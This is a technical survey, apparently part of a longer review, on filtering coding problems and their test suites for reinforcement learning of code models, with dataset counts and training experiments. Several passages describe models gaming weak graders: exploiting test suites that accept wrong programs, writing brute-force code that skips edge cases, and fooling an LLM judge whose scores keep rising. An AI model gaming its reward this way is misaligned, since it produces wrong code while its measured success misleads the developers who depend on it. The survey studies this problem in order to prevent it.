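A solve-rate filter applied before training suits only the model used to measure the solve rates. Nous Research found that Qwen3-14B consistently solved about 10,000 of DeepCoder's 24,000 problems. It recommends removing such problems before training, then removing others during training once the model solves them every time.

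### Broken problems at 0% and 100%

A test with a wrong expected output usually reduces the solve rate to 0. Running a reference solution would also expose the mistake, but some problems don't come with a reference solution.

*MiMo* (2025), a report on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, describes a substitute filter for those problems, which discards a problem if strong reasoning models can't pass any of its test cases in 16 rollouts. This catches test suites that are entirely wrong or that the grader can't run, but it would keep a suite with 99 correct tests and one wrong one.

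At the other extreme, a suite that accepts almost any program gives a solve rate of 100%, and the filter drops the problem as too easy. The filter catches such problems reliably only when the suite is extremely weak. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are correct and the suite accepts 90% of the wrong ones. Then 91% of all programs pass, and the chance that all eight rollouts pass is 0.91^8, or 47%, so the filter would keep the problem more than half the time.

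Filtering during training can remove more of these problems, but it may do so too late. A model that learns to exploit a weak test suite will eventually pass it every time, and the filter will then drop the problem, but only after the model has learned from the false positives.

### Why weak tests survive

Suppose a model solves a hard problem 10% of the time, and the tests are accurate. The chance that eight rollouts all fail is 0.9^8, so the filter drops this sound problem about 43% of the time.

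Now suppose the tests also accept half of the wrong programs. The apparent solve rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. All eight rollouts fail 0.2% of the time and all eight pass 0.8% of the time, so the filter drops the problem only about 1% of the time. Of the programs that pass, 82% are wrong.

If a dataset has 100 problems with sound tests and 100 with weak tests, the filter leaves about 57 of the sound problems and 99 of the weak ones. This raises the share of weak problems from 50% to 63%.

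The table gives the chance that an eight-rollout filter drops a problem, for models of different ability.

| Share of the model's programs that are correct | Accurate tests | Tests that accept half of wrong programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 85% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 43% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 10% |
| 90% | 43% | 66% |

The worst case is the first row, where the model can't solve the problem, yet the filter almost always keeps it if the tests are weak, and every reward goes to a wrong program. Among easy problems, the filter drops those with weak tests more often than those with accurate tests, but weak tests do little harm there because few of the programs are wrong.

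Accepting half of wrong submissions is high for a whole dataset, but not for its worst test suites. In the earlier audit by Shi and colleagues, CodeContests tests accepted about 24% of wrong human submissions. At that rate, the filter would drop the 10% problem about 5% of the time, still far less often than with accurate tests.

Requiring a high solve rate makes this bias worse. *Klear-Reasoner* sampled 16 programs per problem from DeepSeek-R1 and kept problems with a "pass@16" above 0.5, to reduce noise from "faulty or insufficient test cases". Pass@16 usually means that at least one of 16 attempts passes, but the cutoff makes more sense as requiring more than half to pass, which is the paper's stated rule for math problems. Under that reading, a problem that R1 solves 30% of the time has a 2.6% chance of being kept if its tests are accurate, but an 84% chance if they accept half of the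 wrong programs. The rule therefore favors problems with insufficient tests, although it should remove those whose tests reject correct programs.

Some broken problems pass solve-rate filters because models still produce the stored answer. He et al. found math questions in their filtered data that lacked essential information, such as "Which number is greater than 0.7" with no options to choose from. At least one of 16 rollouts had matched the stored answer to each. They suggest that the models had seen similar questions in training or that the answers were easy to guess. They then had two language models judge every math problem for clarity and completeness, which removed another 1,000 to 2,000.

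### Hard problems that look broken

Eight failures are weak evidence that a problem is unsolvable, or even that it would be useless in training. The Skywork-OR1 7B model trained with groups of 16 rollouts and later 32. A sound problem with a 10% solve rate would get at least one pass in 81% of groups of 16 and 97% of groups of 32. The filter therefore drops many problems that the model could usually have learned from.

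The two Skywork-OR1 models also differed in which problems they never solved. The 7B model never solved 28% of the coding problems, while the 32B model never solved 17.1%. Even if the 7B model also never solved any of that 17.1%, the 32B model passed the tests at least once for 39% of the problems that the 7B model never solved.

Training can also enable a model to solve problems it previously could not. Chen and colleagues gave their 7B model 64 attempts at each LiveCodeBench problem before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model solved 30 problems in version 5 of the benchmark and 23 in version 6 that the original had failed on every attempt. A filter that used the original model would have treated all of them as unsolvable.

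Sampling more programs per problem lowers the chance of mistaking a hard problem for a broken one. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a problem with a 5% solve rate will almost certainly have at least one success in 256 attempts. In eight attempts, it has none 66% of the time. To save computing time, a project could run extra attempts only on problems with no success in the first eight. For a problem with a 10% solve rate, 44 attempts in total reduce the chance of wrongly dropping it to 1%.

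*GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes a second stage of math training that used problems the model had failed in all eight attempts but solved at least once in 512. The model's scores on a math competition kept improving. All of these problems came from a pool with verified answers.

Verification matters even more for code, because one pass in 512 attempts could easily be a false positive. If a model can't solve a problem but the tests accept 1% of its wrong programs, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 512 will pass. Choosing problems this way without checking the tests would select problems with weak tests along with the hard ones.

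### Inspecting the problems that no rollout solves

A stronger model can recover some of the hard problems that a weaker one filters out. For the math data in *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral AI's reasoning models, the team first used an older model to remove problems that it never solved or solved too easily. They trained a 24B model on the rest, then used it to grade the entire original set again. According to the report, the older model alone would probably have discarded many difficult but valid problems.

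The team also dropped problems where most of the new model's answers agreed with each other but not with the stored answer. Such agreement suggests that the stored answer is wrong, whereas a solve rate of 0 could also mean that the problem is hard. For code, they checked individual tests in a similar way, by running the solutions that came with each problem. If most of the solutions gave the same output and none gave the stored one, they replaced the stored output with the most common one, so they didn't have to discard the whole problem because of a wrong test.

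*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares two models and removes questions on which the stronger one does worse, since these are more likely to have wrong answers. This comparison is noisy with few rollouts. If both models solve a problem half the time, the nominally stronger one will score lower in about 40% of comparisons with eight rollouts per model. The comparison also can't reliably find weak tests, because weak tests accept wrong programs from both models.

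Chen and colleagues looked at some unsolved problems by hand, but only in math. They found that the questions R1 consistently failed were often ambiguous or contained errors from scanned text. They give no count and don't describe a similar inspection of the coding problems they excluded.

The best measurements come from software-repair tasks based on GitHub repositories. In *The Verification Horizon*, an AI judge checked whether each task's instructions were clear and matched its tests. The judge was much more likely to rate a task low-quality if the model never solved it than if the model solved it often.

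*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* reports an audit of 512 tasks from the SWE-Gym dataset. A 9B model attempted each task eight times, and two families of language models examined the tests for errors. An error counted only if a test rejected an alternative fix that followed the task description. By this standard, 74% of the never-solved tasks had tests that rejected correct fixes and that the audit couldn't repair, compared with 20% of the tasks solved one to seven times. The models examining the tests hadn't seen the solve rates, so the rates couldn't have biased their judgments.

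Dropping the never-solved tasks would remove 57 of the 142 broken tasks in the sample. But these 57 had almost no effect on training, because in nearly every group, all their rollouts failed. Of the groups on broken tasks that had mixed rewards and so changed the model, 96% came from the 85 tasks that the filter keeps.

One of those 85 tasks has a test of the kind described earlier, which requires the exact wording of the original developers' warning. In one group of eight rollouts, all added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the original sentence passed. Four of the other six failed only because of their wording. The reward on this task mostly teaches the model to guess the wording of the warning, even though the 25% solve rate looks ideal for training.

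The solve rate did not help find false positives either. At every solve rate above 0, 19% to 36% of the passing fixes were wrong, so no cutoff would have separated good tests from weak ones.

These percentages probably overstate how many never-solved contest problems are broken. A GitHub issue often leaves out details that the tests require, while a contest statement is supposed to specify every valid output. If a contest problem has passed a check with an independent reference solution, a wrong expected output is unlikely, and eight failures more often mean the problem is hard. Without that check, eight failures are much weaker evidence of whether the problem is hard or broken.

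Some never-solved tasks are also worth repairing. When the SWE-Gym audit added missing requirements to task descriptions, the average number of passes in eight attempts rose by 2.1, while unchanged tasks showed no increase when measured again. Adding a single sentence to one task raised its passes from zero to seven.

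## How many problems each project removed

Projects that filtered TACO kept between 23% and 49% of its 26,443 problems. Many of the problems they removed had nothing wrong with their tests, because the projects also dropped duplicates, problems without a stored solution, and problems that were too easy or too hard for a model. Most projects published only a final count, so it's usually impossible to tell how many problems they dropped because of bad tests.

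### Starting and final sizes

The table below covers the filtering projects from the earlier sections and three other training sets from 2025. Mistral AI built one for *Magistral*, and Meta built another for *CWM* (2025), an open model for research on code generation. Zhu, Cai and colleagues at Tencent built the third in *DRIVE* (2025) to study how the choice of problems affects training.

| Project | Source and starting size | Main rules | Problems kept | Loss from each rule |
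| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code-R1 | 26,000 from TACO; LeetCode, size unpublished | Local validation | 10,000 from TACO, 2,000 from LeetCode | Unpublished |
| DeepCoder | TACO Verified, SYNTHETIC-1, LiveCodeBench; sizes unpublished | Official solution passes, at least five tests, no duplicates, difficulty for some problems | About 24,000 | Unpublished |
| Skywork-OR1 | TACO, LeetCode; sizes unpublished | Complete tests, stored solution passes, no duplicates, then solve rate | 13,700, then about 6,600 (7B) or 5,200 (32B) | Solve rate only |
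| AceReason-Nemotron | AtCoder, LeetCode, Aizu and others; size unpublished | No checker needed, correct and strong tests, solve rate, no duplicates or benchmark overlap | 8,520 | Unpublished |
| Open-R1, Python | Unpublished | Unpublished | 10,000 to 100,000 | Unpublished |
| Open-R1, Codeforces | Codeforces | Labels on problems with incomplete tests | Over 10,000 | None removed for incomplete tests |
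| Magistral | Unpublished | Has solutions and enough tests | 35,000 | Unpublished |
| CWM | Contest websites; size unpublished | No duplicates or benchmark overlap | 81,000 | Unpublished |
| DRIVE | Open repositories, then LiveCodeBench | Difficulty in the second stage | 9,000, then 175 | Second stage only |

Code-R1 is the only project in the table with both a starting and a final size for TACO. Liu and Zhang kept 38% of the problems and removed about 16,000. They don't say how many of these had wrong tests and how many had other faults.

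The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint* breaks DeepCoder's problems down into 7,500 from TACO Verified, 16,000 from SYNTHETIC-1 and 600 from LiveCodeBench. The 16,000 from SYNTHETIC-1 are about 44% of the roughly 36,000 problems that Prime Intellect started with, before it added translations into other programming languages.

Chen and colleagues kept 8,520 problems for AceReason-Nemotron after filtering they call "aggressive". They don't report how many problems they started with, even in the third version of their paper, so the share they removed is unknown.

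After checking the tests for Skywork-OR1, He, Liu and colleagues had 13,700 problems left. They then removed the problems that each model never solved or always solved, which cut more than half of the set. The 7B model never solved 28% (about 3,800) and always solved 24% (3,300), which left about 6,600. The 32B model never solved 17.1% (2,300) and always solved 45.4% (6,200), which left about 5,200. The stronger model ended up with the smaller training set because it always solved so many more of the problems.

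Open-R1's two datasets are harder to compare with the others. The page for *verifiable-coding-problems-python* gives only a broad size range. According to Hugging Face, the Codeforces set includes about 3,000 problems that CodeContests lacks. It labels problems with incomplete tests instead of deleting them, so the number removed depends on which problems each user trains on.

### Why projects kept different parts of TACO

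More projects have filtered TACO than any other collection, so it offers the best comparison. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which distributes TACO, lists 26,443 problems on its *TACO Dataset* page. The Hugging Face user likaixin published a smaller copy, *TACO-verified*, with 12,900 problems.

Two more subsets come from *COBALT* (2026), which trains models to write code over several turns, and *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026). The table also includes *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* and the EvolveCoder dataset by Ruan and colleagues.

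| Subset | Minimum tests | Solutions that must pass | Problems from TACO | Share of 26,443 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TACO-verified | Unpublished | Probably at least one | 12,900 | 49% |
| Skywork-OR1 | No number given | The stored solution | 11,000 | 42% |
| Code-R1 | No number given | Unpublished | 10,000 | 38% |
| EvolveCoder | 5, after rewriting the problem | None | 9,099 | 34% |
| DeepCoder | 5 | An official solution | 7,500 | 28% |
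| *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* | 20 | Unpublished | 6,981 | 26% |
| *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* | 50 | At least one | 6,318 | 24% |
| *COBALT* | 8 | At least one of up to 16 | 6,103 | 23% |

(Some projects used only TACO's training problems, of which there are about 25,400. Their shares would be about one point higher on that basis.)

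DeepCoder's own filter may have removed a smaller share of problems than Code-R1's, even though only 28% of TACO remained afterward. DeepCoder started from TACO Verified. If this was likaixin's copy, someone else had already removed 51% of TACO, and DeepCoder's rules then removed 42% of what was left, compared with the 62% that Code-R1 removed.

The number of reference solutions a check runs also affects how many problems it removes. Suppose 60% of a problem's stored solutions pass its tests. A check that runs one solution at random drops the problem 40% of the time, while a check that keeps the problem if any of 16 solutions passes almost never drops it. *COBALT* uses the second kind of check, but if only 5% of the stored solutions pass, a random 16 will all fail 44% of the time.

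Keeping a problem if any solution passes its tests retains more good problems, but also more problems with several valid answers. Suppose such a problem has no checker, and 5% of correct programs print the stored answer. Testing one random correct solution would keep the problem 5% of the time, and testing 16 would keep it 56% of the time. During training, its tests would then reject the other 95% of correct programs.

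*COBALT* kept slightly fewer problems than *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning*, although it required at least 8 tests per problem instead of 50. The lower minimum can't explain the difference, because any problem with 50 tests also meets it. *COBALT* also drops problems with image links or descriptions under 100 characters, and it converts every problem to read from standard input and print its answer. Some stored solutions may fail after that conversion, or on the server that runs them. *COBALT* doesn't report how many problems each of these steps removed.

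*An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework* reports 7,463 TACO problems with at least 20 tests, while *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning* reports 10,605 with at least 50. Applied to the same data, the lower minimum would leave at least as many problems, so the first project must have started from a smaller copy of TACO or used another rule that its paper doesn't mention.

Skywork-OR1 kept 1,000 more TACO problems than Code-R1. Duplicates don't explain the gap, because He, Liu and colleagues removed near-duplicates from Skywork-OR1, while Liu and Zhang mention no such step for Code-R1. Differences in the sandboxes or in the choice of solutions are more likely causes. Liu and Zhang had trouble with false timeouts while trying out sandboxes, but they don't say whether they lost any problems as a result.

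### How much of the loss comes from bad tests

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning* gives the clearest breakdown, because it reports the number of problems left after each rule.

| Rule | Problems left | Problems removed | Share removed at this step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start with TACO's training problems | 25,433 | | |
| Require at least 50 tests | 10,605 | 14,828 | 58% |
| Require a submitted solution | 7,918 | 2,687 | 25% |
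| Require a solution that passes every test | 6,318 | 1,600 | 20% |

Only the last rule checks whether the tests accept a program that should be correct. It accounts for 1,600 of the 19,115 removals, or 8%. Some of those problems may have had correct tests, since the rule also removes problems the grader can't handle, such as interactive ones.

The order of the rules affects the counts, so the 8% doesn't estimate how many TACO problems have wrong tests. A problem with ten tests, one of them wrong, counts as removed by the 50-test minimum. The solution check removed 20% of the problems that reached it, which is a better guide to how often problems fail the check, at least for those with large test suites. None of the three rules measures how many wrong programs a test suite accepts.

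The second rule removed more problems than the third. A project that relies on reference solutions has to drop any problem without one, regardless of how good its tests are. Many of the 16,000 problems Code-R1 removed may have lacked a reference solution.

#### Duplicates

Ruan and colleagues measured the loss from duplicates separately. They pooled 75,084 problems from five collections, converted each description into a vector, and compared the vectors. When two descriptions had a similarity above 0.9, they kept one at random. This removed nearly 60% of the pool, leaving 30,437 problems, before the team checked any tests.

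| Collection | Before | After | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APPS | 8,765 | 2,295 | 74% |
| Prime Intellect | 16,252 | 5,021 | 69% |
| CodeContests | 13,610 | 4,386 | 68% |
| Codeforces | 10,024 | 4,959 | 51% |
| TACO | 26,433 | 13,776 | 48% |

(The paper's text says that Prime Intellect had the lowest share of problems kept, but by its own counts APPS did.)

These percentages depend on which collections are pooled. A TACO problem with a copy in CodeContests had about an even chance of being kept, but it would not have been removed as a duplicate if TACO were the only collection. The method can also delete problems that aren't duplicates. Codeforces often publishes easy and hard versions of a task with nearly identical descriptions but different input size limits, and a random choice between them may discard the hard one.

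DeepCoder probably has some of this overlap, because SYNTHETIC-1 also draws on TACO. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, the team removed duplicates. But Agentica describes the result as about 24,000 "unique problem-tests pairs", so one problem with two different test suites could count twice.

After removing duplicates, Ruan and colleagues rewrote the remaining 30,437 problems and applied their other filters, which at first left 18,803. Three rounds of new tests brought back 2,839, about a quarter of those removed. Better tests can save a problem that had too few usable tests or looked too easy. The paper doesn't say how many problems each filter removed, so the final loss of 8,795 can't be divided between poor tests and low difficulty.

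#### Difficulty

Difficulty filters can remove more problems than checks on the tests do. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* started with 11,636 problems from CodeContests+ and kept those with a score between 0.2 and 0.9 over ten attempts. This removed 72% of them, leaving about 3,300. Nous Research found roughly 10,000 problems in DeepCoder's set too easy for Qwen3-14B, and removing them would shrink the set by 42%.

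For their second training stage, Zhu and colleagues narrowed 175 LiveCodeBench problems to the 72 hardest, then to 50, then to 25. They describe all 175 as having comprehensive tests, so difficulty was the only reason for the 86% reduction.

Some of the 3,800 problems removed as too difficult, because Skywork-OR1's 7B model never solved them, may also have tests that reject correct programs. Most were probably just hard, because all had passed the reference-solution check.

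#### Benchmark overlap and unsuitable problems

Removing problems that also appear in a benchmark seems to shrink a dataset much less. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework* removed 482 of its 7,463 problems this way, or 6.5%. Chen and colleagues excluded everything released after 1 August 2024, as well as problems that shared a run of 14 words or symbols with the benchmark, but did not report how many problems they removed. Zhu and colleagues instead trained on a version of LiveCodeBench, so their model's score on that version is not a fair test.

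*CodeContests+* reports cutting CodeContests from 13,610 problems to 11,690, a loss of 14%. The team removed unsuitable problems, such as April Fools' Day jokes, but removed none for having weak tests, because it wrote new tests. HardTestGen, which also writes new tests, lost about 18% of its problems. Both losses are far below the 51% to 77% in the TACO table, but TACO's problems may have been harder to save because so many lack a solution.

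The published counts for Code-R1, DeepCoder and AceReason-Nemotron don't show, even roughly, how many problems were removed for bad tests and how many for other reasons. Skywork-OR1's counts separate out only the problems removed because of their solve rates. The script that applies the filters could print the number of problems left after each rule, and publishing those numbers would take a few lines.

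### Later projects that reuse the filtered sets

Many later projects start from a filtered set instead of the original collections. NousCoder-14B, for example, was trained on DeepCoder's 24,000 problems, including any with weak tests that remained after DeepCoder's filtering.

*CodeScaler* (2026) used DeepCoder's data first to train a reward model (a network that scores programs without running them) and then for reinforcement learning. A wrong program that passes the tests can therefore introduce errors into both stages. The paper describes DeepCoder's filters as strict, repeating DeepCoder's own description.

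Other projects filtered DeepCoder's data again. *PaCoRe* (2026) took about 14,000 problems from DeepCoder and another open dataset, then removed duplicates and validated the rest. It also gathered about 29,000 problems from sources including TACO and the USA Computing Olympiad, but it's unclear whether that count is from before or after cleaning. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* combined DeepCoder's data with CodeContests and a Codeforces set and kept 6,753 problems. If it started with all 24,000 problems from DeepCoder, it kept at most 28% of the combined set.

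In *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from September 2026, nearly all the problems that ask for a function are EvolveCoder's rewritten ones. Another source, Nemotron, supplies 9,393 problems, or 31.9% of the set, which implies a total of about 29,400. *Rufus-Air* keeps a problem only if GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, passes its tests at least once. This should catch many of the wrong expected outputs that EvolveCoder's filters can miss, but it also drops problems that are too hard for GPT-OSS-120B.

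Projects that reuse a filtered dataset also lose whatever the earlier filter removed. If a good TACO problem has no stored solution, it won't be in TACO Verified, and a project that starts from DeepCoder's data won't include it either. The project could recover the problem from the original collection and have a current model write the missing solution, but someone would still have to check that solution without relying on TACO's tests.

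The supply of replacement problems is limited. Nous Research estimates that DeepCoder's 24,000 problems are a significant portion of the readily available competitive programming problems that a program can grade. Ruan and colleagues' pool supports this, since it combined five collections and contained only about 30,000 distinct problems. But *CWM* collected 81,000 directly from contest websites. It removed duplicates by matching words or characters, which can miss reworded copies, so the number of distinct problems is probably lower.

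## What weak and incorrect tests do to training

Reinforcement learning with better tests usually produces a slightly better model than training with weaker tests. In most experiments that keep the problems fixed, better tests raise the share of problems the model solves at the first attempt by roughly one to three percentage points, though in one careful experiment the difference was close to zero. AceReason-Nemotron reports much worse effects with weaker tests, but its comparison also changed the problems.

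When a model learns by imitating a stronger model instead of by reinforcement learning, strict filtering can do more harm than the errors it removes, because it discards solutions to hard problems.

### Adding problems with bad tests

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments for AceReason-Nemotron. To study false negatives, they added problems whose tests they couldn't verify or whose official solution failed some of the tests. The model's accuracy on the evaluation set leveled off early and stayed there. To study false positives, they added problems with weak tests, from sources such as DeepCoder's training set. Accuracy dropped suddenly midway through that run.

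They suspect the plateau came from the model abandoning correct algorithms after they failed the tests. This can only happen if another program in the group passes, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every program fails. Such groups would normally slow the improvement rather than end it, which gives their explanation some support.

They suspect the sudden drop occurred because the model learned to ignore edge cases and write brute-force programs that then failed the evaluation's stronger tests. That is plausible, but sudden drops also have other causes. In early math runs, Chen and colleagues found that making two or four updates per batch instead of one caused the variety of the model's outputs to collapse after about 100 steps, with no change to the grading.

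The larger difficulty is that the added problems may differ from the original 8,520 in more than their tests. Easier problems, duplicates or unclear statements could also affect training. Chen and colleagues published the results as curves and do not describe a run that used the added problems with repaired tests. Such a run would show how much of the damage the tests caused.

### The same problems with different tests

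He and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training Qwen3-4B twice, with identical settings, on about 5,000 problems that appear in both TACO and HardTests. One run used TACO's tests and the other used those from HardTests. They took the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the highest validation reward from the first 100 steps of each run and evaluated it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

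In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten does. All figures are percentages.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 38.48 | 52.04 | 56.19 |
| Trained with TACO tests | 36.95 | 51.01 | 57.14 |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.42 | 57.89 | 64.76 |

With only 105 problems, each one is worth almost a percentage point, and the gap in pass@1 between the two runs amounts to 2.6 problems. Another experiment in the same paper suggests how noisy this benchmark is. He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own solutions to 4,989 problems, using only correct solutions, only incorrect ones, or a random choice. The first two sets scored 36.00% and 34.00%. The random set should fall between them, but it scored 32.75%, so chance can shift pass@1 by at least a point or so.

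The gap in pass@10 is harder to dismiss. The percentages correspond to 60 problems solved with TACO's tests and 68 with HardTests. If the HardTests model solved all the problems that the TACO model did plus eight more, a difference this lopsided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If it gained 14 problems and lost six, the probability would be about 12%. Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs, which can be measured only by repeating each run.

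Choosing the best checkpoint adds some luck to both scores but doesn't obviously favor either run. It would matter more if each run used its own tests for validation, because the TACO checkpoint would then have been chosen with less accurate tests. Part of the gap could then come from choosing a worse checkpoint rather than from worse training.

The experiment also can't separate the effects of the two kinds of error, because TACO's tests accept more wrong programs from models and reject more correct ones than HardTests do.

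#### Themis

In a similar experiment with four 7-billion-parameter models, *Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) replaced TACO's tests. Like HardTestGen, it has a language model write the input generators and validators, and takes the outputs from reference solutions.

This produces too many tests to run during training, so they keep about 20 per problem, chosen largely for how well they catch wrong programs. To get those programs, they ask models of different sizes to imitate programmers of different skill. They also keep some of the longest inputs to catch slow programs and some of the shortest to test edge cases. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the tests, the reduced suites caught 94.7% of the simulated wrong programs, compared with 89.3% for TACO's tests.

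The next table gives each model's average score, in percent, on LiveCodeBench and on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two benchmarks of short Python exercises.

| Model | Before training | TACO tests | Themis tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.6 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 57.2 | 57.9 | 59.4 |

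(The paper prints 56.7 for Qwen2.5-7B with Themis tests, but the three benchmark scores average 53.9.)

All four models scored higher with the Themis tests, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. If the tests made no difference, all four scores would still be higher by chance one time in 16. Some of the gain may come from the choice of problems, because Ye and colleagues lost some problems during cleaning and others when their method failed to produce tests.

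Training with TACO's own tests also improved every model, and the two without instruction tuning gained more than 11 points, so most of the benefit of training didn't depend on the better tests. He et al. saw no such gain from TACO, perhaps because their model, Qwen3-4B, was already much better at contest problems and had less to learn from ordinary training.

Ye and colleagues also compared filtered and unfiltered problems, using KodCode's machine-written collection. Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 10,000 random problems lowered its average from 57.2 to 56.7. When they first removed problems that had too few tests or were too easy, the average rose to 57.7. They describe this run as still below the starting model, but their table shows it half a point above. Adding Themis tests to the filtered problems raised the average to 58.8.

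They blame false positives for the failure of the random set. Nearly every program soon passed, so the advantages shrank toward zero and the model barely changed. If so, weak tests would do harm mainly by wasting training rather than by teaching mistakes. But rewards also approach 1 when the problems are easy and the tests are sound. The filter removed both easy problems and thinly tested ones, so its one-point gain can't be credited to test quality alone.

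Ye and colleagues argue that slow positives encourage models to exploit the tests with inefficient programs. Their training runs don't measure this effect separately, since the Themis tests catch both more slow programs and more incorrect ones.

### Random errors and persistent errors

In 2026, several researchers studied grading errors by adding them on purpose. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises with three tests each. With some probability, they swapped passes and failures on every test for a group of rollouts. They drew new random errors each time a problem came up.

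With clean rewards, the model passed an average of 89.0% of the tests for 90 validation problems late in training. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards for up to 20% of the groups, the average stayed surprisingly close, within one point. It fell by 2.0 points at 30% and substantially at 40%. These estimates are uncertain, and the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of up to 2.9 points.

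The formula for GRPO advantages explains the tolerance. Reversing all the rewards in a group turns each advantage *A* into −*A*. If this happens with probability *p*, then

average advantage = (1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × (−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*) × *A*

At a 20% error rate, the average advantage is 60% of its clean value and still has the correct sign. At 50%, it is zero. These figures leave out the clipping that limits large updates and a small penalty for answers without a code block, which Plesner and colleagues left uncorrupted. The penalty complicates the result because the untrained model often ran out of space before finishing its answer, so some of its improvement came from learning to produce code at all, which the noise didn't affect.

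Errors in individual programs did more damage than errors in whole groups at the same rate. The table shows the share of validation tests passed at the end of training with a 10% error rate.

| What the noise reverses | Tests passed | Training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 88.4% | 4 |
| Every result in a group | 88.3% | 6 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 88.1% | 2 |
| All the results for one program | 86.3% | 2 |
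| Individual results | 85.2% | 2 |

Reversing one program's results can put a wrong program above the correct ones in its group. With so few runs, the exact gaps are uncertain.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts from theory that, under this kind of noise, wrong answers die out during training if *r* − *f* is above zero and spread if it is below zero. As before, *r* is the test suite's recall and *f* is the fraction of wrong programs it passes. Above zero, noise mainly slows learning. The paper's experiments added independent random errors to the grading of 10,239 Open-R1 Python problems and trained Qwen2.5-3B on them.

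The average suites in the audits are far above this threshold. For the TACO tests that Shi and colleagues measured, *r* − *f* is about 0.8. Individual problems can still fall below the threshold. A test with a mistaken expected output makes *r* zero, and if any wrong program prints that output, *f* is higher than *r*.

#### Why weak tests are different

A weak test suite makes the same error every time, so its errors don't average out as random errors do. Suppose a model writes a correct program 10% of the time and makes ten different mistakes equally often, 9% each. If a grader randomly passes 10% of wrong programs, programs with any given mistake still fail 90% of the time, and the model gradually stops making that mistake.

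A weak test suite might instead always pass one of the ten mistakes and always catch the other nine. This suite also passes 10% of wrong programs, but the uncaught mistake gets the same reward as a correct program. Training suppresses the nine mistakes that the suite catches. If correct programs and the uncaught mistake keep their original ratio of 10 to 9, the model ends up writing correct programs 53% of the time and making the uncaught mistake 47% of the time, while its measured solve rate is 100%.

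Two of Plesner and colleagues' runs may have included persistent errors like these, although the study didn't simulate them. In these runs, a language model acting as a judge predicted whether each program would pass the tests, and its predictions replaced the real results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model passed 87.1% of the validation tests at its best. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then declined, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. That pattern fits a model learning to produce programs that the judge wrongly accepts, but each judge had only one run, and other explanations are possible.

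#### Training with MBPP's weak tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best test of persistent errors, using those already present in MBPP, a public test suite. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 more to each. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems, five times with the original tests and five times with only the extra tests. Each run lasted 400 steps, and everything else was the same. Zhang registered the main analysis in advance, which prevents choosing the most favorable comparison afterward.

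On 292 held-out problems, scored with the extra tests, the models trained with the stronger tests were ahead by 0.20 points, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. The experiment therefore rules out a large loss from training with the weaker tests. But both versions improved by only about 2 points over the starting model, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the benefit of training.

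The weak tests rewarded many incorrect programs. The model's average training reward was 8.37 points higher with them than with the stronger tests. The false positives were concentrated in 77 of the 250 problems, where 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% in the rest.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the extra tests. Only 47.57% were clearly wrong. The others mostly failed because of time limits or faults in the extra tests, such as invalid inputs or wrong expected outputs. The stronger tests therefore also produced false negatives, so the comparison was between two flawed suites. A suite with no errors might have shown a larger gap.

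False positives made up about the same share of rewarded programs throughout training, as in the example with ten mistakes. The model wasn't discovering new ways to exploit the tests. On 9 of the 11 problems with the most persistent false positives, the characteristic wrong output was already at least as common in the untrained models' false positives as in the trained models'. Zhang also found no growth in the share of false positives in two other small models over 800 steps, although the test on one of them was too weak to rule out growth.

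Developers could also have found most of the weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. This share predicted which problems would produce the most false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

These results may not carry over to contest problems, because MBPP's exercises are short and the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. On a hard contest problem, a larger model could find a brute-force program that passes small tests and come to rely on it. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened in their run. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false positives caused anything from a plateau to a collapse, depending on the pattern of the errors as well as their frequency.

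### More verified problems

Filtering leaves fewer problems to train on, so its benefit has to outweigh that loss. Code-R1 offers a limited test of how much the number of problems matters. Liu and Zhang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on 2,000 LeetCode problems, and separately on those plus 10,000 validated TACO problems.

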